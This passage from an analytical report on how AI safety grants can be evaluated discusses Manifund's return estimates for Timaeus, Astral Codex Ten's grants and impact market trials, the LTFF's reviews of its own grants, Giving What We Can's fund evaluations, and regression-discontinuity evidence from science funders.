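A real early investor's stake would also be diluted, meaning it would become a smaller part of the company each time the company sold new shares. Manifund supposes that Timaeus sold equity every year but doesn't shrink the 2023 donors' stake to match. If Timaeus had sold 20% in each of the three later years (an illustrative figure, since no equity ever existed), the early donors would have kept 80% of their stake each time, or about 51% after three years. Their return would fall to about 27-fold, making the $143,000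 worth $3.9 million. If Timaeus had sold more than about 12% a year, the grant would no longer cover the $5.2 million.

On the other hand, counting each year as a single round probably understates the return. The regrantors gave their money in August 2023, before SFF did, and a start-up's first investors usually get a better price than the next ones. If the regrants had been a separate round, and Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in that round and in each of four later ones, the regrants would be worth $13.1 million after dilution.

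| Version of the calculation | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own figures | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus credited with just under 14% | 36-fold | $5.2 million |
| Only the certain $108 million | 36-fold | $5.15 million |
| 20% sold in each of three later years | 27-fold | $3.9 million |
| Only the certain money, with the same dilution | 18-fold | $2.6 million |
| Regrants as a separate first round, with dilution | 92-fold | $13.1 million |
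| Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants instead of Resolution's | 6-fold | $0.8 million |

The bottom row uses the $3.5 million that Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus in 2025. A year before the merger, the regrants would have been worth less than $1 million by Manifund's method, far less than the programme cost. The merger and one very large grant raised their apparent value ninefold, although the research that the regrantors paid for in 2023 had not changed.

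Manifund chose this example after Coefficient Giving had made its largest AI safety grant ever, and acknowledges that Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. Because Manifund picked a winner in hindsight, the 53-fold return is a poor guide to what donors should expect from the next $5 million, even if this one grant did make up for the rest.

Manifund nevertheless used the figure in its 2026 fundraising appeal, and gave a similar one for Apollo Research. It estimated that Apollo, now a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), had raised about $20 million from investors in 2026, which would imply a roughly 10-fold return on the regrants. Apollo at least has real shares, but investors may buy them for profit, so the price could reflect how much AI companies will pay for testing as well as how much the testing reduces risk.

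### Alexander's portfolio

Alexander's 2025 update on Astral Codex Ten gives a rougher estimate. He put the combined value of the start-ups that came out of ACX Grants at about $50 million. The earliest investors in a company usually get about 5% of it, so as an investor he would have held about $2.5 million in shares. Only about a fifth of his grants had gone to would-be start-ups. If the other four-fifths did equally well, the charitable grants would be worth four times as much, or $10 million, compared with about $3 million spent in total. He calls this "a sanity check" and warns readers not to take it as a real number.

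The start-up half of the sum rests on old valuations of Manifold, Highway Pharmaceuticals and Valuebase, which estimates land values. Alexander thought the companies might have lost value since, and that Manifold in particular had struggled to find revenue. In the same post, he describes Valuebase both as worth $14 million and as having raised $14 million, which would make it worth much more. If it was worth $14 million, the three companies come to $41 million and the charitable part to about $8 million. Applying the same dilution as for Timaeus to his original figures reduces the $10 million to about $5 million, still more than he spent.

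A 5% stake looks generous for some of these grants, though. Manifold got $20,000, and 5% for that amount would imply a valuation of only $400,000.

Alexander made a much larger assumption when he extended the estimate from companies to charities. He multiplied by four, which assumes that a deworming trial or a lobbying group did as well as a typical start-up in his portfolio, and no market price exists to check that. He suspected the result might be too high, because one company supplied much of the value, or too low, because most grantees weren't trying to build anything an investor would buy. AI safety donors can learn very little from it, since none of the three companies works on AI safety.

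### What another funder's money shows

The best argument for this approach is that a large grant costs the funder something, unlike a free rating of 8 out of 10. A funder that gives $160 million to one organisation can't give it to another. Coefficient Giving had also funded Timaeus twice already, and it could ask for plans and references that outsiders never see. A donor with no technical background could reasonably trust Coefficient Giving's opinion of Timaeus over Richardson's.

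The later funding is still the opinion of one funder, and the amount is a bad measure of how favourable that opinion is, because much of it depends on what the plan costs. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and plans to pay well above the usual nonprofit rates and buy a lot of computing. Someone who made an equally important discovery with a laptop and two colleagues would raise far less, so Manifund's method would assign their early donors a far lower return.

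The amount grantees raise later also depends on how much money funders have to give. Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million in 2026, and it encourages grantees to think about how they could spend more. An equally good group would probably have raised less in 2023. Part of the 53-fold return therefore comes from growth in AI safety funding, which the regrantors didn't cause.

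The comparison with a start-up is weakest when it comes to the purpose of the later money. Investors buy shares because they expect the company to make a profit. Coefficient Giving's grant pays for work that Resolution has yet to do. Resolution hopes either to make progress on reliable ways of aligning AI or to find out why the problem is hard. If it spent the entire grant and did neither, the early regrants would still show a 53-fold return. The $32 million could also have gone to other safety groups, so AI safety gains only if Resolution uses it better than they would have.

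The calculation also doesn't isolate what the regrants caused. They made up 24% of the money that Timaeus raised in 2023, so Manifund gives them 24% of the credit for everything that followed. Richardson credited them mainly with an earlier start, and Hoogland also described this benefit to Manifund. Manifund argues that even three months could matter a great deal if AI progress becomes very fast. That may be right, but 24% of $32 million doesn't measure the value of starting three months earlier. Early grants may also help attract later ones, in which case the later funder's approval isn't fully independent evidence that the early grant was good.

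### Paying for projects after they succeed

Nobody has offered to buy the regrantors' stake in Timaeus. Under retroactive funding, funders pay for projects once they can see the results, so somebody would make an offer. A project raises money by selling impact certificates, which entitle the holder to a share of any prize the project later wins. If the project succeeds, a charitable funder buys the certificates for what it thinks the results are worth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, were among the idea's early supporters.

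Suppose a fund would pay $50,000 for a project if it succeeded, and investors think it has a one-in-five chance. Its certificates are then worth about $10,000 in total to investors at the start. If the project fails, the fund pays nothing and the investors lose their money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Update*, the aim was to move the job of predicting success, and the risk of failure, from foundations to "investors with skin in the game". This would also help anyone reviewing the grants, because the fund would have to price every project, including the worthless ones.

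Manifund, which started with the aim of making such markets work, took part in five trials.

| Trial | Investors' money | Prize money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting mini-grants with ACX, 2023 | $33,220 | About $31,000 | 3 of 18 projects made a profit |
| Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest, 2023 | Not published | $225,000 for the whole contest | 5 essays took part, none of them winners |
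| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | Not published | $16,000 | Best projects had no investors |
| ChinaTalk essay contest, 2023–24 | None | $6,000 | Fewer entries than Manifund had hoped |
| ACX Grants market, 2024 | About $50,000 | Promised for 2025 | 12 projects funded |

Only the mini-grants completed the cycle from investment to sale with much outside money. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that five judges valued each project after about six months and that the funders paid the median valuation. The payments totaled $21,125, and only one project made a profit. Alexander and Austin Chen then decided to pay more for two projects they especially liked, which raised the total to about $31,000 and the number of profitable projects to three.

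The profitable project at the original prices was a set of rationality and effective altruism workshops at the University of Maryland. An investor had bought all of its certificates for $300, and the judges valued them at $7,500. The organiser had expected about ten students and got 60. Alexander worked out that the workshops could be worth $100,000 if a few of the students later donated a tenth of their income or did useful work. Most judges chose values between $5,000 and $10,000. They knew how many students had come, but the value depended on what the students would do over the following decades.

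The judges disagreed far more about a project to build an impact market for Indian journalism. One recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others assigned to all 18 projects combined. The other four recommended relatively little, and the median was $1,000. Alexander felt he had failed the project, because it wasn't finished and he had to guess at its prospects, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. He offered to pay up to $10,000 later if it succeeded.

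Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that investors had been betting on what the judges would find promising, and one thought a market would need at least five years to beat ordinary grants. Alexander replied that he had kept the trial short to learn quickly, and compared it to selling a start-up's shares partway through its growth. That is a fair defence of a test run, but it leaves a serious difficulty for AI safety, because people may not know for decades, if ever, whether a piece of research reduced the risk from advanced AI.

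Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, mainly because he and Chen were sceptical of what the investors had chosen. The investors put the most money, $8,000, into subsidising bets on a prediction market, which the judges didn't particularly want. Nobody invested in a forecast-based news site that its creator had priced at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. Manifund rated the trial higher, giving it 6 out of 10 in the comments and 7 in its review of the year. It pointed out that a relative of the founder had supplied $7,400 of the $8,000, so the investment was little evidence of what outside investors thought.

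Later trials tested changes to the design. In the Manifold Community Fund, the funder offered to buy certificates every month so that investors would get feedback sooner. According to Manifund (2024), nobody accepted an offer until the last round, because each offer covered only the work done so far and holders always expected to get more by waiting. The judges grew tired of the work, and the final valuations came a month late. The best projects had gone ahead without investors, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

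The more ambitious 2024 ACX market included AI safety proposals. Applicants whom Alexander hadn't funded could sell certificates, and five funders, including the LTFF and SFF, agreed to consider buying them a year later. They promised to value a finished project like a proposal that was certain to succeed. Manifund (2024) put the funders' combined giving at between $5 million and $33 million a year, so successful projects could in theory have received large sums.

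Investors put in only about $50,000, at prices that valued the 12 projects at about $200,000 in total. Manifund recruited 24 of these investors when the market attracted less interest than it had hoped, and gave them $500 each from a donor to invest. One got an extra $5,000, so together they directed about $17,000 of the total. Many left thoughtful comments and seem to have enjoyed it, but they couldn't lose their own savings, the risk that was supposed to make investors careful. Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?*, written in 2026, doesn't report any payments to the investors.

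### Why the trials stalled

In its review of 2023, Manifund said that retroactive funders were the hardest to recruit, because most donors think about what their money will make happen and see little reason to pay for something that already exists. It also struggled to find expert investors, and because projects were slow, everyone waited a long time for feedback. By May 2024, it still hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions, and both investors and founders found the auctions confusing.

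In 2026 Manifund concluded that small trials of impact markets weren't worth the complication. A market needs people to study each project, which takes about as much effort for a $5,000 project as for a much larger one. Chen proposed a conference session on the future of impact markets, with several of the idea's best-known supporters among the speakers, but nobody signed up. He still thinks markets are the best way to coordinate large-scale giving. For now Manifund plans to demonstrate markets with "fake dollars", and the Timaeus calculation is easiest to understand as one such demonstration.

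A commenter gave two further reasons for doubt: most projects that a market pays for would have happened anyway, and founders have little incentive to join unless they are confident that someone will pay for good work. The trials support both points. The news site and the best Community Fund projects went ahead without investors, and founders in the 2024 market had only a promise that five funders would consider paying. Even a large, well-funded market would not show whether the early money was needed, since a retroactive funder pays for a good result either way.

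Readers of Manifund's Timaeus post suggested a simpler arrangement. If a small funder gives a group $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, the first $50,000 of the large grant could go back to the small funder. SFF already has a similar system for some of its early grants. The arrangement would give funders less reason to wait for each other to give first, and it would return money to people who spot good groups early. But small funders would do best by backing whatever Coefficient Giving was going to support anyway. Their repayment rates would reflect how well they predict its decisions, and they would have less reason to fund projects it overlooks.

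## Can a fund judge its own grants? Unpublished reviews and outside checks

Impact markets were supposed to get outsiders to price every project. Without them, the people who know most about a grant are usually the ones who made it. The LTFF had each applicant's proposal and its managers' reasons for approving grants, and it required grantees to send progress reports every six months. Managers also scored each grant from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact.

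When Sempere searched public records, he could see the fund's published reasons, but not the progress reports or the managers' scores. One manager wanted to use the scores to learn whether the fund should back anything a single manager loved or wait for the group to agree. The fund could test this by checking how grants turned out when the scores differed widely.

The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when money became scarcer. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the scores to work out that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it made earlier that year. This figure measures how far the bar moved. It doesn't show that those grants went badly, because the managers gave the scores before anyone had done the work.

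### How the fund looked back

A reader of an early LTFF grant report asked whether the fund planned to follow up on its grants. A manager replied that the fund didn't have enough time to, but that he would look closely at past grants when the same people applied again. He thought he would review them better when a decision depended on it. The fund later told donors that it also informally reviewed grants that had been controversial or had gone especially well or badly.

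Checking past work when a grantee applies for renewal makes sense for deciding on the next grant, but it gives managers a skewed view of how the fund's grants turned out. People whose projects collapsed, or who left the field, have little reason to apply again, so managers study the successes more closely than the failures.

The fund's best public example of looking back at its own grants has this problem. Oliver Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of Alexander Turner's alignment research, but by 2023 he considered the grants to Turner probably among the LTFF's best in recent years. Turner had found more of interest than Habryka expected in an approach he had thought would lead nowhere. An outsider couldn't have written this assessment, because it depends on what Habryka believed beforehand. But Turner had already received four grants, and Habryka was explaining a fifth. A researcher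 who gave up after one grant would be much less likely to get such a careful assessment.

Donors also asked whether the managers forecast the results of their grants, and Habryka said they didn't. At LessWrong, writing a useful set of forecasts had taken him at least five to ten hours, and he doubted that five opinionated managers could agree on the questions for many grants. Someone suggested a quicker method, in which managers would predict whether they would still be very excited about a grant in one, two or ten years. Another participant preferred that a trusted outsider give the later rating, since managers could talk themselves into staying excited. Either version would have given reviewers a record of the fund's expectations, which Sempere had to reconstruct from its published reasons.

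### The evaluations the fund promised

In 2023 another grantmaker asked the LTFF what share of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work several years later. A manager answered that the fund had published nothing on this but was carrying out retrospective evaluations, including one of upskilling grants, and expected to publish them eventually. Quick internal checks suggested that the grants were often useful, and the manager hoped to share firmer data within a few months. To reduce bias, the fund was mostly trying to work with outside groups, though the manager said those groups would probably still be part of the effective altruism movement.

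By mid-2024 the fund had commissioned some evaluation work and was unhappy with the results. The manager who reported this agreed that the fund should publish more about how its grants had turned out, and thought finding a better approach should be a priority for the rest of the year. They wanted to assess different kinds of grant separately, including technical AI safety, AI governance, public communication and biosecurity.

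It isn't clear what was wrong with the commissioned work. The evaluators may have done a poor job, which is easy to believe because few people understand the field well enough to judge it. They may also have concluded that the grants achieved little. The manager's interest in better solutions suggests the first explanation, but outsiders can't check. Even a fund that acts in good faith will probably find more faults in a critical review than in a flattering one, so the fund shouldn't be the one to decide, after reading a review, whether it is good enough to publish. The fund could instead publish the review with its own objections attached, leaving out anything grantees had shared in confidence.

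In September 2025 calebp posted a check of about 18 careers that had taken him twenty minutes, a much smaller exercise than the fund had described two years earlier. When the fund closed in August 2026, its lead, Caleb Parikh, didn't cite any evaluation of its grants in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

### The $100,000 video game

While the fund was looking for a better evaluator, an EA Forum user called Nicolae went through its grants database out of curiosity. His *Review of Past Grants* (2024) describes a $100,000 grant made in July 2022 to the company Lone Pine Games. The money was for making and marketing a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off even when that would prevent it from reaching its goal. Almost two years later, he could find no mention of the game except on the EA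 Funds website.

The manager who had evaluated the application replied that the grant was bad in retrospect because the creator didn't seem to have done very much with it, though the game might still come out. He said he wouldn't make the grant again, but he partly defended the original decision. He argued that the fund had made it when money was abundant and good projects were hard to find, and that most early-stage ventures produce nothing. He also said that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates.

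The manager was unusually frank in public about this failure, but was replying to a critic who had already found it. Nicolae claimed to have found numerous other cases, many of them worse, including video makers who had published almost nothing and researchers without a single paper. He didn't list or count them, so readers can't tell whether the game was typical. A fund manager asked for his list to compare it with the grantees' private progress reports, which would have shown how often a project that looks unproductive from outside has produced something.

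The fund's private information also mattered for the video game grant. When someone asked whether the fund could get its money back, a manager replied that he believed the grantee had put in the promised hours. An outsider couldn't have known this, and it makes the grant look more like a failed attempt than a misuse of money. The fund hadn't paid in stages. The manager thought tying payments to results might have been better, but said that agreeing on the criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application.

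Nicolae also doubted that the game would have been worth $100,000 even if it had been finished and decent, since Robert Miles had already explained the problem on YouTube. The fund's own managers disagreed about the value of such games. One pointed to an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips, which attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days and explained the main ideas accurately. He knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it and thought it had almost no traceable effect. The manager who had approved the new game knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through the old one, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

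Commenters wanted the fund to pay for a proper review and suggested spending 2% to 8% of its budget on evaluation. Two percent of the $12.16 million it paid out between January 2022 and April 2023 is about $243,000. That is only about $740 for each of the 327 grants, but it would pay for a fairly thorough look at 50 of them. A cheaper proposal was to send grantees a form showing what they had promised in their applications, ask how much of it they had done, and audit some answers at random. Unlike the ACX grantees, they would at least not have to remember their original expectations.

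### What Giving What We Can checked

In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can looked at the LTFF as a whole rather than at one grant, and listed it as one of two top-rated funds for reducing global catastrophic risks. The other is the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Giving What We Can decided to split the money in its own catastrophic-risk fund equally between the two.

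It gave three main reasons for recommending the LTFF: the fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, it could put more money to use, and there was no clearly better option. It also wanted the fund to record its reasons more fully and answer applicants faster. None of these findings is about what past grants achieved. A fund can attract excellent applicants and choose sensibly among them but still be wrong about which kinds of research make AI safer.

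The companion report, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), gives a better idea of how such a check works. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each fund, including planning and correspondence. Longview shared almost all of its reasoning on several of the fund's grants, and for the rest it shared the versions it had written for donors. It also shared some or all of its reasoning on six grants or grant investigations from its other work. Some documents had key details removed for confidentiality.

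Most of this work tested Longview's reasoning. Townsend examined one technical grant closely, looking for serious gaps in the argument for it, and found none. But he didn't have the expertise to check the main premises, so he had to trust Longview and its advisers. An outsider without that expertise can tell whether a case is coherent and whether the funder considered the obvious objections, but is much less likely to discover that the funder's experts are wrong.

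Townsend also checked the results of one older grant. Longview had forecast how the grantee would do on several measures, and he found from public information that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. This is a better test than most published reviews offer, because Longview made the forecasts in advance and someone else compared them with the outcome. But it covers only one grant, to an organisation Townsend already knew. Longview told him that it now checks its forecasts only when it renews a grant, so its record will tend to leave out the failures, as the LTFF's did.

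Giving What We Can wasn't a complete outsider either. It had started the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants, and written the fund's public reports itself until partway through the evaluation. It and Longview were also part of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures, which sponsored EA Funds too. Townsend prominently disclosed his charity's ties to Longview and warned that readers would have to trust its judgement to a significant extent.

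He found no good reason to think that an extra dollar would do more at one fund than at the other. He thought Longview's process needed less improvement, but didn't conclude that its grants were better. The LTFF was more likely to pay for projects that nobody else would fund, while Longview's fund was more likely to replace money from other donors. The equal split therefore mostly reflects how little Giving What We Can could learn about the grants' effects in the time it had.

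Both funds are closing in 2026. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the charity approached eight possible replacements about being evaluated, but only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation, probably in early 2027, of the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

Giving What We Can doesn't think its 2023 verdict applies to the LTFF's successor. It does see one good sign, which is that the LTFF's managers gave the new fund about $1 million they could have granted to others themselves. This is fairly weak evidence, because it relies on the outgoing managers' judgement, and their lead is also advising the new fund.

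### Four verdicts on Manifold

The prediction-market site Manifold received money from ACX Grants and the LTFF, so its founders and both funders have given their opinions of it.

| Judge | Date | Grant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold's founders | 2022 | $20,000 from ACX Grants | 9 out of 10 |
| Linchuan Zhang, LTFF | 2022 | $200,000 from the LTFF | Felt really good about it |
| Linchuan Zhang, LTFF | June 2023 | The same $200,000 | More confused about its value, but broadly glad |
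| Scott Alexander | 2025 | $20,000 from ACX Grants | A standout success, with trouble finding revenue |

Zhang's opinion changed although he thought Manifold was performing as well as he had expected or somewhat better. He explains in the report by Bergal and colleagues that start-up valuations and the money available to effective altruist projects had both fallen since he recommended the grant, so the same $200,000 could have paid for something more valuable by 2023. This is a sensible way to consider whether to make such a grant again, but it means his later verdict depends partly on changes in funding conditions.

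The size of the grants also explains some of the difference between Zhang and Alexander. If a grant to Manifold produced $100,000 worth of good, that would be five times what Alexander gave but only half of what the LTFF spent. Their aims also differed. Zhang originally recommended the grant to get three strong engineers working together on effective altruist projects, and hadn't needed to believe in play-money prediction markets, so by that standard the grant could succeed even if the website failed.

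The judges agree that the team was capable and built things quickly, which they could see directly, but they differ on how much that was worth. Their agreement would be more convincing if they were independent, but the founders were rating themselves, Zhang had recommended one of the grants, and Alexander had funded the other and later ran an impact market with one of the founders.

### What managers know, and what they choose to publish

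Funders can judge some grants that outsiders can't. According to Bergal and colleagues, the 52 grantees who asked the LTFF for privacy received $1.41 million, about 12% of what it paid out in those sixteen months. One manager regretted that the fund's notable advocacy grants were private. Leaving such grants out of a review could make the fund look better or worse than it was, and only the fund could tell which.

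Managers also remember, at least for a while, what they hoped a grant would achieve. Zhang recommended a $71,000 grant for work on US prediction-market regulation and later wrote that he was still a bit confused about how happy to be with the result, though he continued to think the original decision was good. He may well be right. But unless a manager writes down in advance what would count against a decision, almost any result is compatible with the decision having been good, and hindsight makes this problem worse.

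A manager who reviews an old grant is often judging their own decision, and may also need donors to think well of it. Zhang's comments appeared in a report in which the LTFF said it ideally wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. The comments express more doubt than a fundraiser would normally include, which is a reason to take them seriously. Donors still can't tell how many equally doubtful verdicts the managers didn't publish, because the fund wrote detailed accounts of only some grants.

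Giving What We Can found clear evidence of selective publication in its own work. In almost every case where Townsend could read Longview's internal reasoning, Longview had considered a grant's possible harms or the case against it, but Giving What We Can left this out of the public reports it wrote. Townsend accepted much of the blame on behalf of his charity. He thought the LTFF published less about its grants but was more even-handed in what it did publish.

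Friendships are harder to deal with. LTFF managers flagged conflicts of interest in the spreadsheet they used to vote on applications, but a manager can become friends with a grantee after the vote, or want to avoid embarrassing a former colleague. Conflicts of interest came up again when the fund decided to distribute some of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had started. Lightcone waived its 5% fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A reader approved of the waiver but pointed out that the bigger risk was bias in who got the money, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

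More staff and better data wouldn't remove every difficulty. GiveWell, which funds global health programmes, reviewed about $45 million of its grants to five programmes that help governments deliver health services. It concluded that the grants had broadly met their goals and that it would make them again, but it was highly uncertain about this because it couldn't establish what would have happened without the money. Its data sources disagreed, and the pandemic had disrupted some of the work. GiveWell could at least measure how many people the programmes reached, while AI safety funders rarely have anything comparable to count.

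The Transformative AI Fund intends to be more open than its predecessor. EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports with some assessment of impact and totals that include private grants, and says donors should judge the fund by these reports. It expects to release the first before the end of 2026. Because the fund opened only in August, that report can show whom the fund chose and how quickly it answered them, but little of what the grants achieved.

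## What a stronger test would need: unfunded applicants and enough grants

Information about grantees alone can't show what they would have done without the money. The best evidence on that comes from people who applied to the same fund for the same purpose and didn't get a grant. The audit of 17 training programmes found no published comparison with such people, and no AI safety funder seems to have published one either. Chris Clay, who compiled more than 600 profiles of alumni from nine AI safety fellowships, asked in January 2024 for someone to work out how many would have entered the field anyway, but apparently nobody has.

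### Just above and just below the line

Grantees are usually more promising than most rejected applicants, so the fairest comparison is between applicants close to the cutoff. Suppose a fund scores applications for upskilling grants from 0 to 10 and funds everyone who gets at least 7. The difference between an applicant who scored 7.1 and one who scored 6.9 is probably little more than chance in the scoring. If 68% of the people just above the cutoff end up in the field, compared with 60% of those just below it, the grant probably caused most of that 8-point gap. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. In the full version, they plot the outcome against the score, fit a line on each side of the cutoff and measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff. *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* compares the cutoff to random assignment in a trial,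 because the two groups should match even on traits that nobody measured.

The method fails if the score doesn't decide who gets the money. A manager who likes an applicant who scored 6.8, below the cutoff, and funds her anyway has put someone unusual into the funded group. The method also needs a good number of applicants close to the cutoff, and a small fund may have only a handful in each round.

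The comparison can also be skewed when rejected applicants get money from other funders. Suppose a stipend raises anyone's chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points, but half of the people just below the funding cutoff get a similar stipend elsewhere. The comparison will then show a gain of only 10 points. That understates what a stipend does, but it is closer to what a donor to this fund wants to know. It is incomplete even for the donor, because the other funder might have supported somebody else if it hadn't funded the rejected applicant.

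Competition for jobs distorts the result in the opposite direction. If a grantee beats a rejected applicant to a post, the comparison shows a gain, even though the field would have the same number of researchers whichever of them got it.

### What science funders' records show

Large science funders keep scores for thousands of applicants, so researchers have made this comparison several times. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch programme that awards grants of €250,000 to recent PhDs. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring more success.) The programme funded applicants strictly in order of score, so the researchers could compare the two lowest-ranked winners in a competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

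Of the narrow winners, 26% went on to win a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in funding than the losers, not counting the first grant. By 2018, 10 to 16 years after the competitions, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. Later funding didn't jump between neighbouring ranks elsewhere on the list, which is good evidence that the early grant caused the difference.

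The grant advanced the winners' careers but had no visible effect on how much they published or how often other scientists cited them. Reviewers who trace careers or measure returns by later fundraising would call these grants a success. If early money attracts later money whether or not the work gets better, a large later grant is weaker evidence of the first one's value than it seems.

Some of the gap arose because losers gave up, with only 40% of them applying for a mid-career grant, against 59% of the winners. Among those who applied, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won, so giving up accounts for roughly 5 of the 16 points. Part of the apparent benefit of a grant may therefore be harm from rejection, which nobody would have suffered without the fund.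 Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. Small AI safety funds could do that too, at almost no cost.

A replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, found a much smaller effect in almost 110,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of people with an early grant won a later one, compared with 15% of those without. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, with about a 9% probability that the true difference went the other way. Most of the overall gap came from which applicants the funders had picked. An AI safety fund that compared all its grantees with all its rejected applicants could overstate its effect several times.

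*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who narrowly missed. The grants averaged $1.3 million. Narrowly missing a grant raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. Some who disappeared may have carried on with other funders' money, but the effect is still large for people who had already trained for years.

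In the first five years, 16.1% of papers by the near misses who stayed were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. Wang and colleagues argue that the setback itself improved the near misses. Another possible explanation is that the weaker near misses quit, leaving a stronger group. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed enough narrow winners with few highly cited papers to equalise the dropout rates, and the near misses still did better.

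The replication found a similar advantage, but only among people who had applied again. Among all applicants, near misses and narrow winners had about the same citation rates. The most likely explanation is that rejected scientists reapply mainly when their work is already going well. An AI safety fund would get a similarly misleading result if it followed up only the rejected applicants who were still in the field, since they would look impressive no matter how much rejection had harmed the others.

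NIH postdoctoral fellowships are closer to upskilling grants, because they pay young researchers to train under a mentor. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) estimates that a fellowship led to about one extra publication over five years, a 20% increase. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) found that a standard research grant, worth about $1.7 million, also produced only one extra publication. The effect may be small partly because scientists turned down for an NIH grant find money elsewhere. A fellowship cost about $49,000 on average in 2008, so by this crude measure these small grants to individuals were much better value.

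Regression discontinuity may not suit these fellowships. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, warn that it doesn't fit many science-funding schemes. After reviewers score the applications, NIH staff review them again and can pass over one with a good score in favour of their institute's priorities. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, instead compared fellows with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. The fellowship raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points. Of all these results, this is the closest to AI safety funders' question about who stays in the field.

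Not every programme shows a benefit. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* reports that Russian grants to young medical researchers did not increase their publications or citations compared with those of rejected applicants.

### Where the analogy breaks

These studies make it plausible that small AI safety grants have a modest effect on careers, but they can't be used to estimate its size. A Dutch winner got €250,000 and a prestigious award that every later committee would recognise. Someone with a $30,000 stipend gets less money and less prestige. But the Dutch and American applicants already had doctorates and mostly had somewhere to work, whereas a stipend may decide whether a software engineer can try AI safety at all.

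Career stages in science also hardly change from one decade to the next, so a professorship 10 to 16 years later is a meaningful outcome to measure. AI safety has grown so fast that a person rejected one year might easily find a job or another funder the next. Few donors in the field would wait a decade for an answer.

Small funders' procedures also make a stronger test difficult. Regrantors don't rank applicants, and many of their grants go to people they already know, so there may be no rejected applicants to compare. The LTFF used scores, but its managers also discussed applications, and its threshold for funding changed at the end of 2022. Matching, which Heggeness and colleagues used, would be more realistic for such a fund. It can adjust for degrees and publications, but not for qualities the managers liked but never wrote down.

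There is some reason to think that AI safety applicants near the line are interchangeable. LawrenceC, writing online, collected one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The ratings hardly changed on average, but individual ones moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers had started out as "below average". Some of the few people who matter most may therefore be near the line, which weakens the objection from ML4Good's selector that studying near misses teaches us nothing about them. But the ratings are one researcher's opinion of 60 people, and in the selector's experience, the lowest-rated people he admitted never turned out to be the best.

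### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose 60% of applicants would stay in the field without a grant and 75% would with one. A fund wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25)]² ÷ 0.15²

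The 0.675 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. The test would need about 152 people with grants and 152 without. This number depends heavily on the size of the effect.

| Share who stay without a grant | Share who stay with a grant | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 82 |
| 60% | 75% | 152 |
| 60% | 70% | 356 |
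| 60% | 65% | 1,471 |

The bottom row is the discouraging one, because the NIH fellowships achieved a gain of about 5 points. With 18 people in each group, the number in calebp's career check, a fund would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting even the 15-point rise. Regression discontinuity needs more people than the table shows, because it has to estimate the slope on each side of the cutoff as well as the jump.

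The LTFF's published acceptance rates imply that it rejected about 1,150 applications between January 2022 and March 2024. If a fifth of those were close calls, and a third of the close calls were for upskilling, that leaves fewer than 80 people. Training programmes also have small numbers, with cohorts that range from about a dozen people to a little over a hundred. The specialist who audited 17 of these programmes therefore proposed pooling their data, which would show whether such programmes work on average but not whether any particular one does.

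### When one grant in fifty matters most

To judge a fund that depends on rare large successes, a reviewer needs a sample big enough to contain some.

Sempere rated or searched for 23 LTFF grants. If one grant in 50 produces most of a fund's value, a random sample of that size has about a 63% chance (0.98^23) of including none of those grants.

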